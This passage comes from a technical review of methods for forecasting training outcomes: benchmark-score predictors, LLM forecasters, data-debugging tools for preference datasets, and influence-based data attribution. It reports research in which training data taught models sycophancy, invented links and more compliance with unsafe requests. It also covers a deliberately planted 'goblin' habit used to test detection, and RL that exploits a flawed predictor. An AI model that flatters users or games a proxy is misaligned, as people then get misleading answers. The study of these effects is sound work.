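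R² does take the size of the errors into account, but only relative to how much the outcomes vary. Its formula can be rewritten as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{s^2}$$

An RMSE of 3.5 and an R² of 0.96 imply that s is about 17.5 points, since 3.5² is 4% of 17.5². The spread is very wide because the collection includes small, repetitive and deliberately corrupted datasets, some of which ruin the model.

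Suppose a developer is choosing between cleaned versions of one dataset, and the versions' scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points. If the error stays at 3.5, R² becomes 1 − 12.25/9 = −0.36, so the developer would make smaller errors by predicting the average score for every version. The full tool, with its error of 1.47, would still have an R² of 0.76, but this would fall to 0.04 if the standard deviation were 1.5 points.

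These figures are based on the assumption that the error is the same size on similar datasets as on very different ones. The error on similar datasets could be smaller, if the largest errors come from the ruined runs, or larger, if the tool mostly works by recognising obvious defects. Error figures for groups of closely matched candidates would settle the question, but Luo and colleagues don't report them.

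Their summarisation test shows how much the spread of outcomes affects R². They trained on versions of SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and predicted ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The full tool's R² was 0.83, compared with 0.99 on MMLU, mostly because the summarisation scores varied less, with a standard deviation of no more than about 6.5 points. The tool's RMSE was 2.67 points, which would have given an R² of 0.98 if the scores had varied as much as they did on MMLU.

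In the summarisation results, early-stop extrapolation has a smaller RMSE than the perplexity method (3.36 against 5.17) but a lower R² (0.56 against 0.66). This can't happen on the same runs under the paper's formula for R². Both R² values equal the square of the reported r, so the column may contain squared correlations instead. RMSE and the share of forecasts within a stated distance avoid this ambiguity.

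### From scores to decisions

Luo and colleagues tested the go/no-go rule at five thresholds. They published percentages, which the table below converts into approximate numbers of runs, using their stated test set of 370. (Their breakdown by training settings fits 268 runs better. The proportions are the same either way.)

| Threshold | Runs that reach it | Runs selected | Selected runs that reach it |
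|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 163 | 161 | 156 |
| 55% | 141 | 134 | 134 |
| 60% | 112 | 102 | 102 |
| 65% | 71 | 65 | 62 |
| 70% | 11 | 33 | 9 |

The tool does very well at the 50% threshold, where about 156 of the 161 selected runs succeed and it misses only about seven successes. At 70%, only about 9 of 33 selected runs succeed, so a developer who trusted the forecasts would mostly launch runs that fail. Yet the published compute saving is highest at this threshold (86.2%), because it depends on how few runs the developer launches.

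The 70% row may contain a misprint. At every other threshold the tool selects slightly fewer runs than succeed, but here it selects three times as many. The paper also reports that the tool kept 84.0% of the successes, which is impossible with 11 successes (keeping nine would be 81.8%). If the true success rate were about 10.5% instead of the printed 2.9%, the row would fit the others.

If the printed figure is right, a small upward bias in the predictions for runs that scored between 65 and 70 could plausibly explain the poor result. There were about 60 such runs and only 11 that scored above 70, so the bias would push many near misses over the threshold, where they would outnumber the real successes.

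The results at lower thresholds are also partly due to the spread of the candidates' scores, which puts most runs far from any one threshold and makes them easy to classify. At a threshold of 50%, the tool makes the wrong decision on only about 3% of runs. Suppose instead that all the candidates' true scores were spread evenly within three points of the threshold, and the tool's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.47. The tool would then make the wrong decision about 19% of the time, even though its predicted scores would be just as accurate.

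### Averages, probabilities and intervals

Researchers use the word "calibrated" for several properties, and a developer may need more than one of them.

- Calibrated averages. Among runs with a forecast of 60, the average score is 60. In symbols, E[R | P = p] = p.
- Calibrated probabilities. The tool states a probability of reaching the threshold. Among runs with a stated probability of 80%, 80% reach it.
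- Interval coverage. Ranges with a stated coverage of 80% contain 80% of the actual scores.

Calibration on average is the easiest kind to achieve. A tool that predicts the average score for every run achieves it, but is useless for choosing which runs to launch.

Calibrated averages also don't give the probability that a run will succeed. Suppose two tools with perfectly calibrated averages each forecast a score of 56, and the threshold is 55. If their errors follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1.47 and 3.5, a run with that forecast has about a 75% chance of reaching the threshold with the first tool and about a 61% chance with the second.

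Luo and colleagues conclude from their calibration curves that a developer can read a predicted score as an approximate probability of success. Their figure groups runs by predicted score on the horizontal axis and labels the vertical axis as the success rate. TuneAhead's points lie close to the diagonal, so a predicted score of 40 would correspond to a success rate of about 40%.

This can't be right if success means reaching a fixed score. An accurate tool's curve should then be a steep step, with a success rate near zero for forecasts well below the threshold and near 100% for forecasts well above it. The threshold results confirm this, since only about seven of the roughly 209 test runs with forecasts below 50 (3%) reached 50. The points on the diagonal make sense if the vertical axis shows the average score in each group. In that case the curves are good evidence of calibrated averages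 but no evidence about probabilities.

TuneAhead gives a single number for each run, so interval coverage isn't measured. Across all the test runs, 95.1% of forecasts were within three points of the actual score. For runs with the higher of two learning rates and the smallest batch size, only 82.8% were. That appears to be 24 of 29 runs, and it is the worst of six groups, so some of the shortfall may be chance. Still, a developer who uses those settings shouldn't expect a range of three points either side of the forecast to contain the actual score 95% of the time.

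### Building a range for a new run

The bootstrap gives too narrow a range for a new run's score. In this method, the researcher redraws the past runs at random many times, refits the predictor on each sample and takes the spread of the resulting forecasts as the range. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that this range measures how uncertain the fitted curve is but leaves out how far a new run may land from the curve. With enough past runs, the range shrinks even though new results scatter as much as before.

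The paper recommends conformal prediction, which uses the predictor's errors on completed runs it hasn't learned from. Suppose there are 19 such runs and the developer wants 90% coverage. The developer sorts the 19 errors by size and makes an interval that extends the 18th smallest error either side of the new forecast. If the new run is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the interval has at least an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of containing the run's actual score.

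This works only if the new run is like the calibration runs, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. *Practical Scaling Laws* covers forecasts for larger training runs, where the condition fails if the calibration runs are all small. It proposes sorting the existing runs along the axis being extrapolated, such as compute, and measuring the errors of forecasts made along that axis.

Ranges are still uncommon in this field. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives them for the benchmark scores of untested models, and notes that earlier work gave only single figures. Luo and colleagues set aside about 12% of their runs for calibration, enough to attach a range to each forecast, but they report no ranges.

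### Language models as forecasters

A language model can also make the forecast directly, after reading about the data and the training plan. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that revise a training dataset over many rounds. After each revision, a fixed procedure trains a small model on the data and returns its score. In the forecasting test, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-3 had to predict the score, with an uncertainty interval, before every training run except the first.

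Their forecasts were closest on a search task, with average errors of 0.64 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 1.55 for Kimi-3. But scores on this task changed slowly, which makes small errors easier to achieve. In one of GPT-5.6-Sol's ordinary runs, the score rose from 32.6 to 41.5 over 19 evaluations, or about half a point per round. If most rounds brought a gain, using the last score as the forecast would have given an error not much above half a point. Yuan and colleagues don't report that comparison. They tested each model once per task and don't say how often the scores fell inside the stated intervals.

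That last omission matters because language models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) found this on rough estimation problems, where coverage levelled off well below the target even at higher stated confidence levels. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also found that coverage was too low, and corrected it with a conformal method that widens each range in proportion to its stated width. The same correction could work for training forecasts, but it would need a set of completed runs for each model.

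Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, build the missing comparison into their measure. Each forecaster sees the first 20% of a real training run, along with its settings, description and code, and predicts the rest of the curve. Their skill score compares the forecaster's error with the error from repeating the last observed value:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of repeating the last value}}$$

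They take a geometric average of the ratio over many runs. On the loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66, so its error was about a third of the baseline's. The best conventional curve-fitting method, which uses only the numbers, scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43, while the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13.

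A forecast made 20% of the way through a run saves less than one made beforehand, and loss is easier to predict than behaviour. None of the 11 language models or the other methods could reliably predict which runs would fail, which is the most serious problem for a go/no-go rule. Luo and colleagues argue that failures are often easier to detect than successes, because one serious defect is enough to ruin a run. This may be true of datasets full of duplicates or wrong labels, but less true of failures that start late in a run that looks healthy.

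Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, asked language models which of two programs would perform better on a machine-learning task, instead of asking for a score. They gave the models a description of the task, a report on its data and both programs, which AI agents had written. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode was right on 61.5% of 18,438 pairs and GPT-5.1 on 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. The pairs come from only 895 programs on 26 tasks.

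Running both programs and comparing their scores on validation data picked the one that did better on the final test 72.2% of the time. The best language model therefore achieved about half of that method's improvement over guessing, in seconds instead of hours. It did less well when ranking five programs, putting the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the rank correlation was only 0.22. These models date from late 2025. In a small test by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed by a described code change.

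Zheng and colleagues also asked the models for a confidence level with each answer, and describe them as well calibrated because accuracy rises with confidence. But rising accuracy only shows that the confidence levels are in the right order. A model that was right 55% of the time when it stated 80% confidence, and 65% of the time when it stated 90%, would pass that test and still be badly overconfident. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) suggests that training can make calibration worse. Its models learned to choose the better of two research ideas, but rewarding them only for right answers seems to have made them more decisive and, when their confidence was low, less well calibrated.

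### What happens when developers search for high forecasts

A predictor is calibrated for a particular pool of candidates, and a developer who uses it to find better candidates changes that pool. Suppose 100 proposed changes to a training recipe all have a true benefit of zero, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest forecast will be about 2.5 points, entirely because of error.

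Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, studied a strong version of this problem. They had one language model read the results of 100 real experiments and predict how much a proposed change would lower the validation loss. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write proposals that the first rated highly. Testing every proposal with a real run would have taken far too much compute, about 1.15 million GPU-hours for 25,600 proposals in their example.

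The average real gain from the proposals equals the average predicted gain plus the average prediction error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{real gain}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{predicted gain}] + \mathbb{E}[\text{real gain} - \text{predicted gain}]$$

Reinforcement learning raises the predicted gain without any information about the predictor's error, so the proposals can drift towards changes that the predictor overrates. When the predictor kept its original 100 records throughout, it eventually ranked new proposals worse than random guessing.

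Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by periodically running real training on some of the highest-rated proposals and giving the results to the predictor. The predictor still replaced most of the training runs, but it needed these checks to stay reliable. With them, the second model learned to write proposals that produced real gains on tasks that weren't in its training. Its proposals for standard language models beat those of GPT-6-sol on average, even when GPT-6-sol could read the results of 300 real experiments.

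## The view that a predictor should name the behaviours a dataset will teach

Rankings and score forecasts both depend on a test chosen in advance. A developer may correctly forecast a model's benchmark accuracy and still release a model that invents web links or flatters people with bad ideas. With ordinary testing, developers find such behaviours only after training, and only if somebody thought to look for them. On this view, a predictor is most valuable when it warns of behaviours the developer has no test for.

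Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues for this view with an example from Dolci, the open set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. Some of its prompts ask for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred response writes the scene in vivid detail, and the rejected one politely declines. It is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for this. Ai2, the research institute that built the dataset, accepts the point and contrasts the pond stories to compliance with harmful requests, which researchers already knew to measure (Ai2, 2026).

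The way Ai2 made the dataset helps explain why it contains such pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response in about half of the pairs, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The larger model's response counts as preferred whatever it contains, so these pairs can reward habits that nobody chose to teach.

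Goodfire is an interpretability company: it studies what happens inside models. It has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, by Bhalla and colleagues, gives the technical account.

### How the method works

The method rests on a standard result about preference training. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x before training, and let r(x, y) be the reward, which measures how strongly the preference data favour that response. The ideal trained model gives the response a probability of

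$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where β sets how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. If flattery adds 0.7 to the reward and β is 1, a flattering answer becomes about twice as likely relative to an otherwise identical plain one, because e^0.7 is about 2. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, such as flattery, length and refusal. The concepts that best separate preferred responses from rejected ones are then the ones the model should learn.

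They use a sparse autoencoder to find these concepts without a prepared list. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and the autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to rebuild each list from a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as bold text or an apology. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, of which about 128 are active on a typical token.

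The dataset-wide version of the method has five steps.

1. The researchers pass every preferred and rejected response through the model as it is before DPO, and record how often each feature is active.
2. They group features that tend to be active together, which gives 814 clusters. One behaviour usually involves several features.
3. They sort the preference pairs into 512 groups according to the concepts that appear in either response. This step ignores which response was preferred, because otherwise the groups would already contain the pattern that the method is looking for.
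4. They score each pair on each cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case and 0 otherwise. The score u is the average over the cluster's features.
5. They compare the average score inside each group of pairs with the average outside it:

$$\Delta = \bar u_{\text{inside}} - \bar u_{\text{outside}}$$

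Suppose a cluster of refusal features has an average score of −0.30 on requests for violent fiction and −0.05 on everything else. Δ is −0.25, so the data discourage refusals more on these requests than on others. Subtracting the average on everything else removes effects common to the whole dataset. For example, if preferred responses are generally longer, they will activate more features of every kind. The researchers keep only differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data, and GPT-5-mini writes a short description of each cluster from examples.

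Another version of the method starts from the prompts. It selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express some concept, such as speculative physics. It then measures how the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones in those pairs, compared with the rest of the dataset. This can reveal that the data reward praise on physics questions even if they don't reward it elsewhere.

### What the R² figures cover

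To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO. They gave the model prompts from Dolci before and after training, and used the autoencoder to measure how much each cluster's activity in its answers had changed. The dataset-wide predictions matched these changes with an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.58 for predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt.

Both figures are probably squared correlations, since the predictions are differences between two sets of training responses, not forecasts of how much the model will change. If so, the correlations are about 0.95 and 0.76, and neither measures whether the predicted changes were the right size.

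The gap between the two figures matters because the lower one applies to the kind of behaviour that motivates the method. Dataset-wide features mostly concern formatting, stock refusals and the general tone of an assistant, which developers can easily measure anyway. The prompt clusters are much more specific and often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. The researchers suggest that clusters this small may not change the model noticeably. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the tool does not reliably predict which rare patterns in a dataset the model will learn.

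Because the test prompts came from Dolci, the comparison also can't show how the model behaves on requests unlike those in its training data. It could therefore miss emergent misalignment, which can appear on questions unrelated to the training data.

Outside tests did support one of the predictions. The method identified parts of Dolci that reward compliance with unsafe requests. On standard safety benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of harmful responses rose from 15.7% before DPO to 21.7% after it. The rate also rose from 12.0% to 13.2% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and from 9.0% to 14.3% in the 32-billion-parameter one. This is better evidence than the R² figures that the method can predict behaviour developers care about, although most of them already test for harmful compliance.

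The R² figures also don't test the descriptions that a developer would read. If GPT-5-mini described a flattery cluster as "detailed and supportive answers", R² would be the same, but the developer would get no useful warning. Goodfire plausibly argues that its method has an advantage over asking a language model to read the dataset, because the language model would have to guess what training will teach. But the R² figures come without a comparison to that approach, so they don't show how large the advantage is.

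### Behaviours that a general test misses

Bhalla and colleagues wrote new tests, each with 100 prompts, for four behaviours that the prompt-based version had flagged. All four increased after DPO.

| Behaviour | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a benchmark from its description | Share of prompts | 8% | 25% |
| Writing the odd genre of fan fiction | Average content score | 3.26 | 3.87 |
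| Inventing links on sensitive topics | Number of dead links | 37 | 412 |
| Praising the user on physics questions | Rating by a language model | 1.32 | 2.18 |

The physics result is the best argument for looking beyond general tests. Goodfire expected DPO to increase sycophancy overall but found almost no change on a suite of 15 sycophancy tasks. Yet when users asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions, the trained model praised them, while the earlier version had answered neutrally. The test prompts included fake equations, and the training data contained preferred responses that told confused users they were thinking deeply.

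An average over many kinds of prompt can hide such a change. Suppose a model begins to flatter users on 80% of nonsensical physics questions, and one in a thousand test questions is of this kind. Its overall rate of flattery rises by only 0.08 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect.

How much sycophancy appears to change during training also depends on the model and the test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the pairs from the large and small models raised the rate more than training only on the pairs that a GPT model had judged. The paper attributes the effect to neutral data. If examples that don't display sycophancy can still teach it, a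 developer who searches the dataset for flattering responses will miss some of the risk.

The four successes also don't show how often the tool is wrong. Bhalla and colleagues picked them as some of the most interesting and egregious cases from a method that compares many combinations. In the dataset-wide version, 512 groups and 814 clusters make more than 400,000 combinations before filtering. A developer would want to know how many of the tool's top 50 warnings come true and how many of the model's new behaviours are missing from the list, but the published results don't include either figure.

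Even a correct warning may not identify the full cause. When the researchers removed the fan-fiction cluster from the preference data before training, the content score was 3.91, slightly higher than when they kept it. They later found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage.

For now, the tool is more useful for suggesting tests than for replacing them. The researchers used it to decide to test for flattery in physics, but they had to train the model to find out that its praise score would rise from 1.32 to 2.18.

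### The goblin test

Nobody has a complete list of the behaviours an ordinary dataset teaches, so nobody can count the ones a tool has missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in the dataset, because they then know what to look for.

Bhalla and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins habitually. They rewrote 5% of the responses in the fine-tuning data, and replaced both responses in about 5% of the preference pairs so that the preferred one mentioned goblins and the rejected one did not. They changed the fine-tuning data as well because DPO can hardly teach a habit that a model almost never shows beforehand, unless the settings are so aggressive that they damage its other abilities. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions.

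This experiment mainly tests whether Goodfire's pipeline can fix a known problem, though Goodfire presents it as validation that the pipeline can also find one. The researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini for answers with and without goblins, and took the difference between the model's average internal activity on the two sets. The resulting goblin direction perfectly separated the two kinds of answer on 200 new prompts. The researchers then tried four techniques to discourage the model from learning to mention goblins during DPO. One deducted reward from responses in proportion to how strongly they matched the direction, and another removed the goblin words from training. All four greatly reduced mentions of goblins.

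This is good evidence that a developer can suppress a behaviour once somebody has identified it. It is weak evidence that a developer could discover an unknown behaviour, because the researchers built their detector from labelled examples of the behaviour they had planted. In a test of discovery, the analysts would not know what had been planted. One team could plant different behaviours in some datasets, leave others untouched, and ask another team to list what each dataset teaches. The first team could then count the missed behaviours and the false alarms.

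Success in a blind test would still not guarantee success on natural behaviours. The goblins appeared in about 5% of the pairs, 50 times the share of a typical prompt cluster. They are also easy to spot because they involve a single unusual word that appears in the preferred response and not in the rejected one, which is the pattern the method measures. A natural behaviour may be spread over many features, or may come from data that don't display it, as in subliminal learning. The way researchers train a behaviour in can also affect how easy it is to detect.

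A planted behaviour is more informative when the tool fails to find it. If a predictor misses a habit that appears in half of the model's answers, a developer shouldn't trust it to find subtler ones. Researchers could find a tool's limit by planting the same habit in 5%, 1% and 0.1% of the data and checking at which percentage the tool stops listing it.

### One factor behind many predictions

A high correlation over many behaviours can come from a single correct prediction. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study from the MATS research programme, found this problem in its own results.

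The researchers studied 265 values that a model can express in its answers, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. Their test has 43,960 queries, each involving an implicit choice between two values. A language model rates how strongly an answer favours each value, and the value with the higher rating wins. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into a score for each value, much as a rating system does for chess players. The outcome is the change in each score after training.

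To predict these changes after DPO, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on preferred and rejected responses. In simplified notation, the prediction for value v is

$$P_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)\cdot d_v$$

where N is the number of preference pairs, h⁺ and h⁻ are the activity on the preferred and rejected responses, and d_v is a direction that represents the value, taken from example answers. The prediction is high if the preferred responses express the value more than the rejected ones do. Unlike the sparse-autoencoder method, this one needs a list of values in advance, but the list is long enough to include many that a developer would not think to test.

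In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short companion paper, Sun, Conmy and Engels reported a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes over Olmo 3 7B's DPO stage. But they also found that most of the change came from the model refusing less, and concluded that their method was probably just detecting this.

Refusal can affect many values at once because refusing is often the strongest way to express one. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for example, by refusing to reproduce a book. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable example answers that are refusals. When a model starts refusing less, values with high refusal scores tend to fall together.

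A tool could look as good as the published result without any information about the individual values. Suppose half of the values depend on refusal, and all of them fall below the other half in the ranking of changes. A tool that uses only this fact, and orders the values at random within each half, will have an average rank correlation of about 0.75.

The researchers tried to remove the problem with a new version of the test, which had queries less likely to lead to refusals and no refusals among the example answers. The changes still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly, so the common factor may be something broader, such as caution. The directions representing the values also overlap a lot. Much of the variation among them lies along two axes, one roughly separating safe from unsafe values and the other emotion from logic. Predictions based on only the main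 axes were sometimes slightly better than those based on the full directions.

The method also gave similar predictions from 1% of a dataset. This means it needs little compute, but it also suggests that the signal it uses is spread throughout the data. A 1% sample of Dolci would contain only two or three of the 260 pairs in a typical prompt cluster, so it could hardly reveal a habit like physics flattery.

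### Partial correlation and the one-factor baseline

One remedy is to compare the tool with a baseline that uses only the suspected factor. If refusals are likely to fall, the baseline predicts larger drops for values with higher refusal scores. A tool that does no better than this baseline has not shown that it can predict individual values.

Partial correlation measures whether the tool adds anything to the baseline. It is the correlation between predicted and actual changes after subtracting what the factor can account for in each. If P is the tool's prediction, R the actual change and F the baseline's prediction, then

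$$\rho_{PR\cdot F} = \frac{\rho_{PR} - \rho_{PF}\,\rho_{RF}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{PF}^2)(1-\rho_{RF}^2)}}$$

where ρ_PR is the rank correlation between predictions and actual changes, and the other two correlations involve the baseline. The following invented example compares two tools with the same headline result.

| Correlation | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with actual change | 0.75 | 0.75 |
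| Prediction with baseline | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Baseline with actual change | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Partial correlation | 0.11 | 0.67 |

For tool A, the numerator is 0.75 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.03 and the denominator is about 0.26, which gives 0.11. Nearly everything tool A gets right could also be predicted from the refusal scores. For tool B, the numerator is 0.75 − 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.35 and the denominator is about 0.52, which gives 0.67.

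The baseline alone has a correlation of 0.80, higher than either tool alone. Combining it with tool B, using the best weights, raises the correlation to about 0.90, while adding tool A leaves it at about 0.80. A developer should therefore check each tool's partial correlation as well as which method has the highest correlation on its own.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* defends its methods by pointing out that the predictions sometimes correlate with the actual changes better than the refusal scores do. This is a good defence, because a tool that beats the baseline must have a positive partial correlation, but it applies only to some of the models trained for the paper.

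They also argue that a refusal score is a fixed property of a value and can't be used to predict whether a particular dataset will make refusals more or less common. Their method can predict that direction. This is a fair objection to any baseline that learns the direction from the finished model. A fairer baseline would predict it from the data, perhaps by counting refusals among the preferred and rejected responses. If such a count worked as well as their method, the 265 predictions would amount to one prediction about refusal. That prediction would still be useful, since a developer would want to know if a dataset will weaken a model's safeguards.

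Another experiment suggests that a model's internal activity contains information beyond the obvious content of the data. Some of Olmo's safety-related values fell after it was trained on faulty code. A method that used only text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text, couldn't predict this from the harmless-looking coding prompts. Predictions based on the model's activity correlated moderately with the changes.

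Partial correlation removes only the effects of measured factors. If the refusal score measures caution imperfectly, some of the effect of caution will remain and make the tool look better than it is. Partial correlation also doesn't make the 265 related values independent pieces of evidence.

The same check would be useful for the R² of 0.9, where response length and formatting are obvious candidates for a common factor. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one formatting habit, such as bold text, most techniques also reduced others, such as tables and emojis, so these habits evidently don't change independently. A partial correlation that controlled for how closely each feature cluster follows length and formatting would show how well the method predicts everything else.

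### Errors in size and direction

The methods in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* rank which values are likely to rise most, but don't predict the size of the changes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on bad financial, medical and sporting advice. The three datasets pointed in almost the same direction along the two main lines of variation, and the trained models did end up with similar values. But the predictions didn't show how openly misaligned the models would become.

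An experiment with reversed labels shows that the average difference between preferred and rejected responses is not enough to predict how much training will change a model. The researchers trained Olmo on a set of preference pairs, and separately on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The changes were larger with the swapped labels, which reinforced the model's existing caution, than with the original labels, which worked against it. If the average difference determined the outcome, the changes would have been equal and opposite, because swapping the labels changes only its sign.

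For one dataset, the method got even the direction of the change wrong. In the harmlessness part of HH, a preference dataset from Anthropic, the preferred responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make Olmo safer. Olmo became less safe instead. According to the researchers, this happened because the preferred responses were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. Suppose Olmo would refuse to help with a burglary, while the preferred response gives vague help and the rejected one gives detailed help. The pair favours vague help over detailed help but contains no refusal, so training on it can make Olmo more likely to give vague help and less likely to refuse.

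The sparse-autoencoder method could fail in the same way, because it also compares preferred responses only with rejected ones. A developer can check for this problem before training by having the model answer a sample of the prompts. If the preferred responses are less safe than the model's answers, a prediction that training will make the model safer deserves little trust.

A single training run also makes it hard to separate errors about a value from errors about the dataset. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses a design that could help. It trains four base models on one value at a time, using both DPO and ordinary fine-tuning, and measures how each run changes many values it did not target. The results form a matrix G, in which G(v₁, v₂) measures how well training on value v₁ carries over to value v₂.

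With such a matrix, researchers can look at v₂ alone and check whether a tool correctly predicts which training sets raise it most. A tool that uses only information about which values depend on refusal would fail this test, because a value's refusal score is the same for every training set. A developer needs the same comparison to choose the dataset that will teach the least flattery.

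## What data attribution learned from checking predictions against retraining

Data attribution scores each training example by its effect on one output of a model, such as the loss on a single test question. Researchers call that output the query. The scores can be used to predict training outcomes because they estimate how the query would change if some of the examples were missing. Retraining without those examples shows whether the estimates were right. Researchers have made this comparison since 2017, and many popular methods have done badly. Some of the tests were also flawed, and the same flaws could mislead a developer judging a tool that predicts the outcome of a whole training run.

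### Influence functions and leave-one-out retraining

The most direct measure of an example's effect is leave-one-out retraining. The researcher trains on the full dataset D, trains again without example z, and compares the outcome f on the query:

$$\Delta_z = f(\theta_{D\setminus z}) - f(\theta_D)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters after training. Measuring this for each of 20,000 fine-tuning examples would take 20,000 extra runs.

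An influence function estimates the same quantity without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought this older statistical tool to deep learning in 2017. The method works out how the best-fitting parameters would shift if z counted slightly less in training, then extends that shift in a straight line until z counts for nothing. With N training examples, this gives

$$\Delta_z \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

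∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on z, measures how strongly z pulls on the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the data as a whole resist that pull. ∇f measures how much the outcome changes when the parameters change.

Suppose the model is a single number, trained to minimise half its average squared distance from the data points 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best number is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 would lower it to 2, a change of −2. Here H is 1 and the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula gives −6/4 = −1.5, which has the right sign but is a quarter too small. With 1,000 data points, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small.

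Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched retraining for a simple linear classifier. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow neural networks but often wrong for deep ones, and that accuracy varied with the test question and the training settings. The formula assumes that training reaches a single best solution, but a deep network has many good solutions, and training usually stops before it fully reaches any of them.

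Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that influence functions approximate the effect of training the finished model further with less weight on z, rather than the effect of retraining. This further training includes a penalty for moving far from the current parameters and predictions. The approximation can be useful for studying a finished model, but a developer who wants to skip a run needs to know what a new run would produce.

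Later work returned to the original question by following each example's effect through the steps of training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation this takes by dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and second derivatives as steady within each. The method needed only six checkpoints and predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models whose training was stopped early or had several stages. The influence formula uses only the final parameters, so it can't account for a model partly forgetting its first stage of training during its second.

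Other researchers concentrated on scale. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model it had been applied to before was a vision model with 300 million. The paper validated its shortcut by comparing it with ways of estimating influence that need much more computation. This comparison is evidence that the calculation is accurate, but it doesn't show that the formula predicts what retraining would do.

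### The linear datamodeling score

Leave-one-out retraining is a poor test and takes a lot of compute. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared nine attribution methods in *dattri*. All nine predicted leave-one-out results better than chance on a linear model, but none did on neural networks. Six of the nine did beat chance on neural networks when the test removed many examples at once.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced that second test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Let M be the number of subsets and R the number of seeds (here R is a count, not the result of a run). The version with several seeds has five steps.

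1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset with R different seeds, and average the outcome on the query over the seeds.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Calculate Spearman's rho between the M sums and the M average outcomes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every query, using the same trained models, and average the results.

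In symbols, with Q queries,

$$\text{LDS} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_{q,i}\Big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R} f_q(S_j, k)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

where S_j is subset j, τ is an attribution score and f_q(S_j, k) is the outcome on query q after training on S_j with seed k.

Suppose a dataset has four examples, A, B, C and D, with scores of 4, 3, 1 and −2 for one query. The outcome is the probability, in per cent, that the model answers correctly. With four subsets and two seeds each, the test takes eight runs.

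| Subset | Sum of scores | Outcome, seed 1 | Outcome, seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 60 | 68 | 64 |
| A, C | 5 | 65 | 67 | 66 |
| B, D | 1 | 61 | 57 | 59 |
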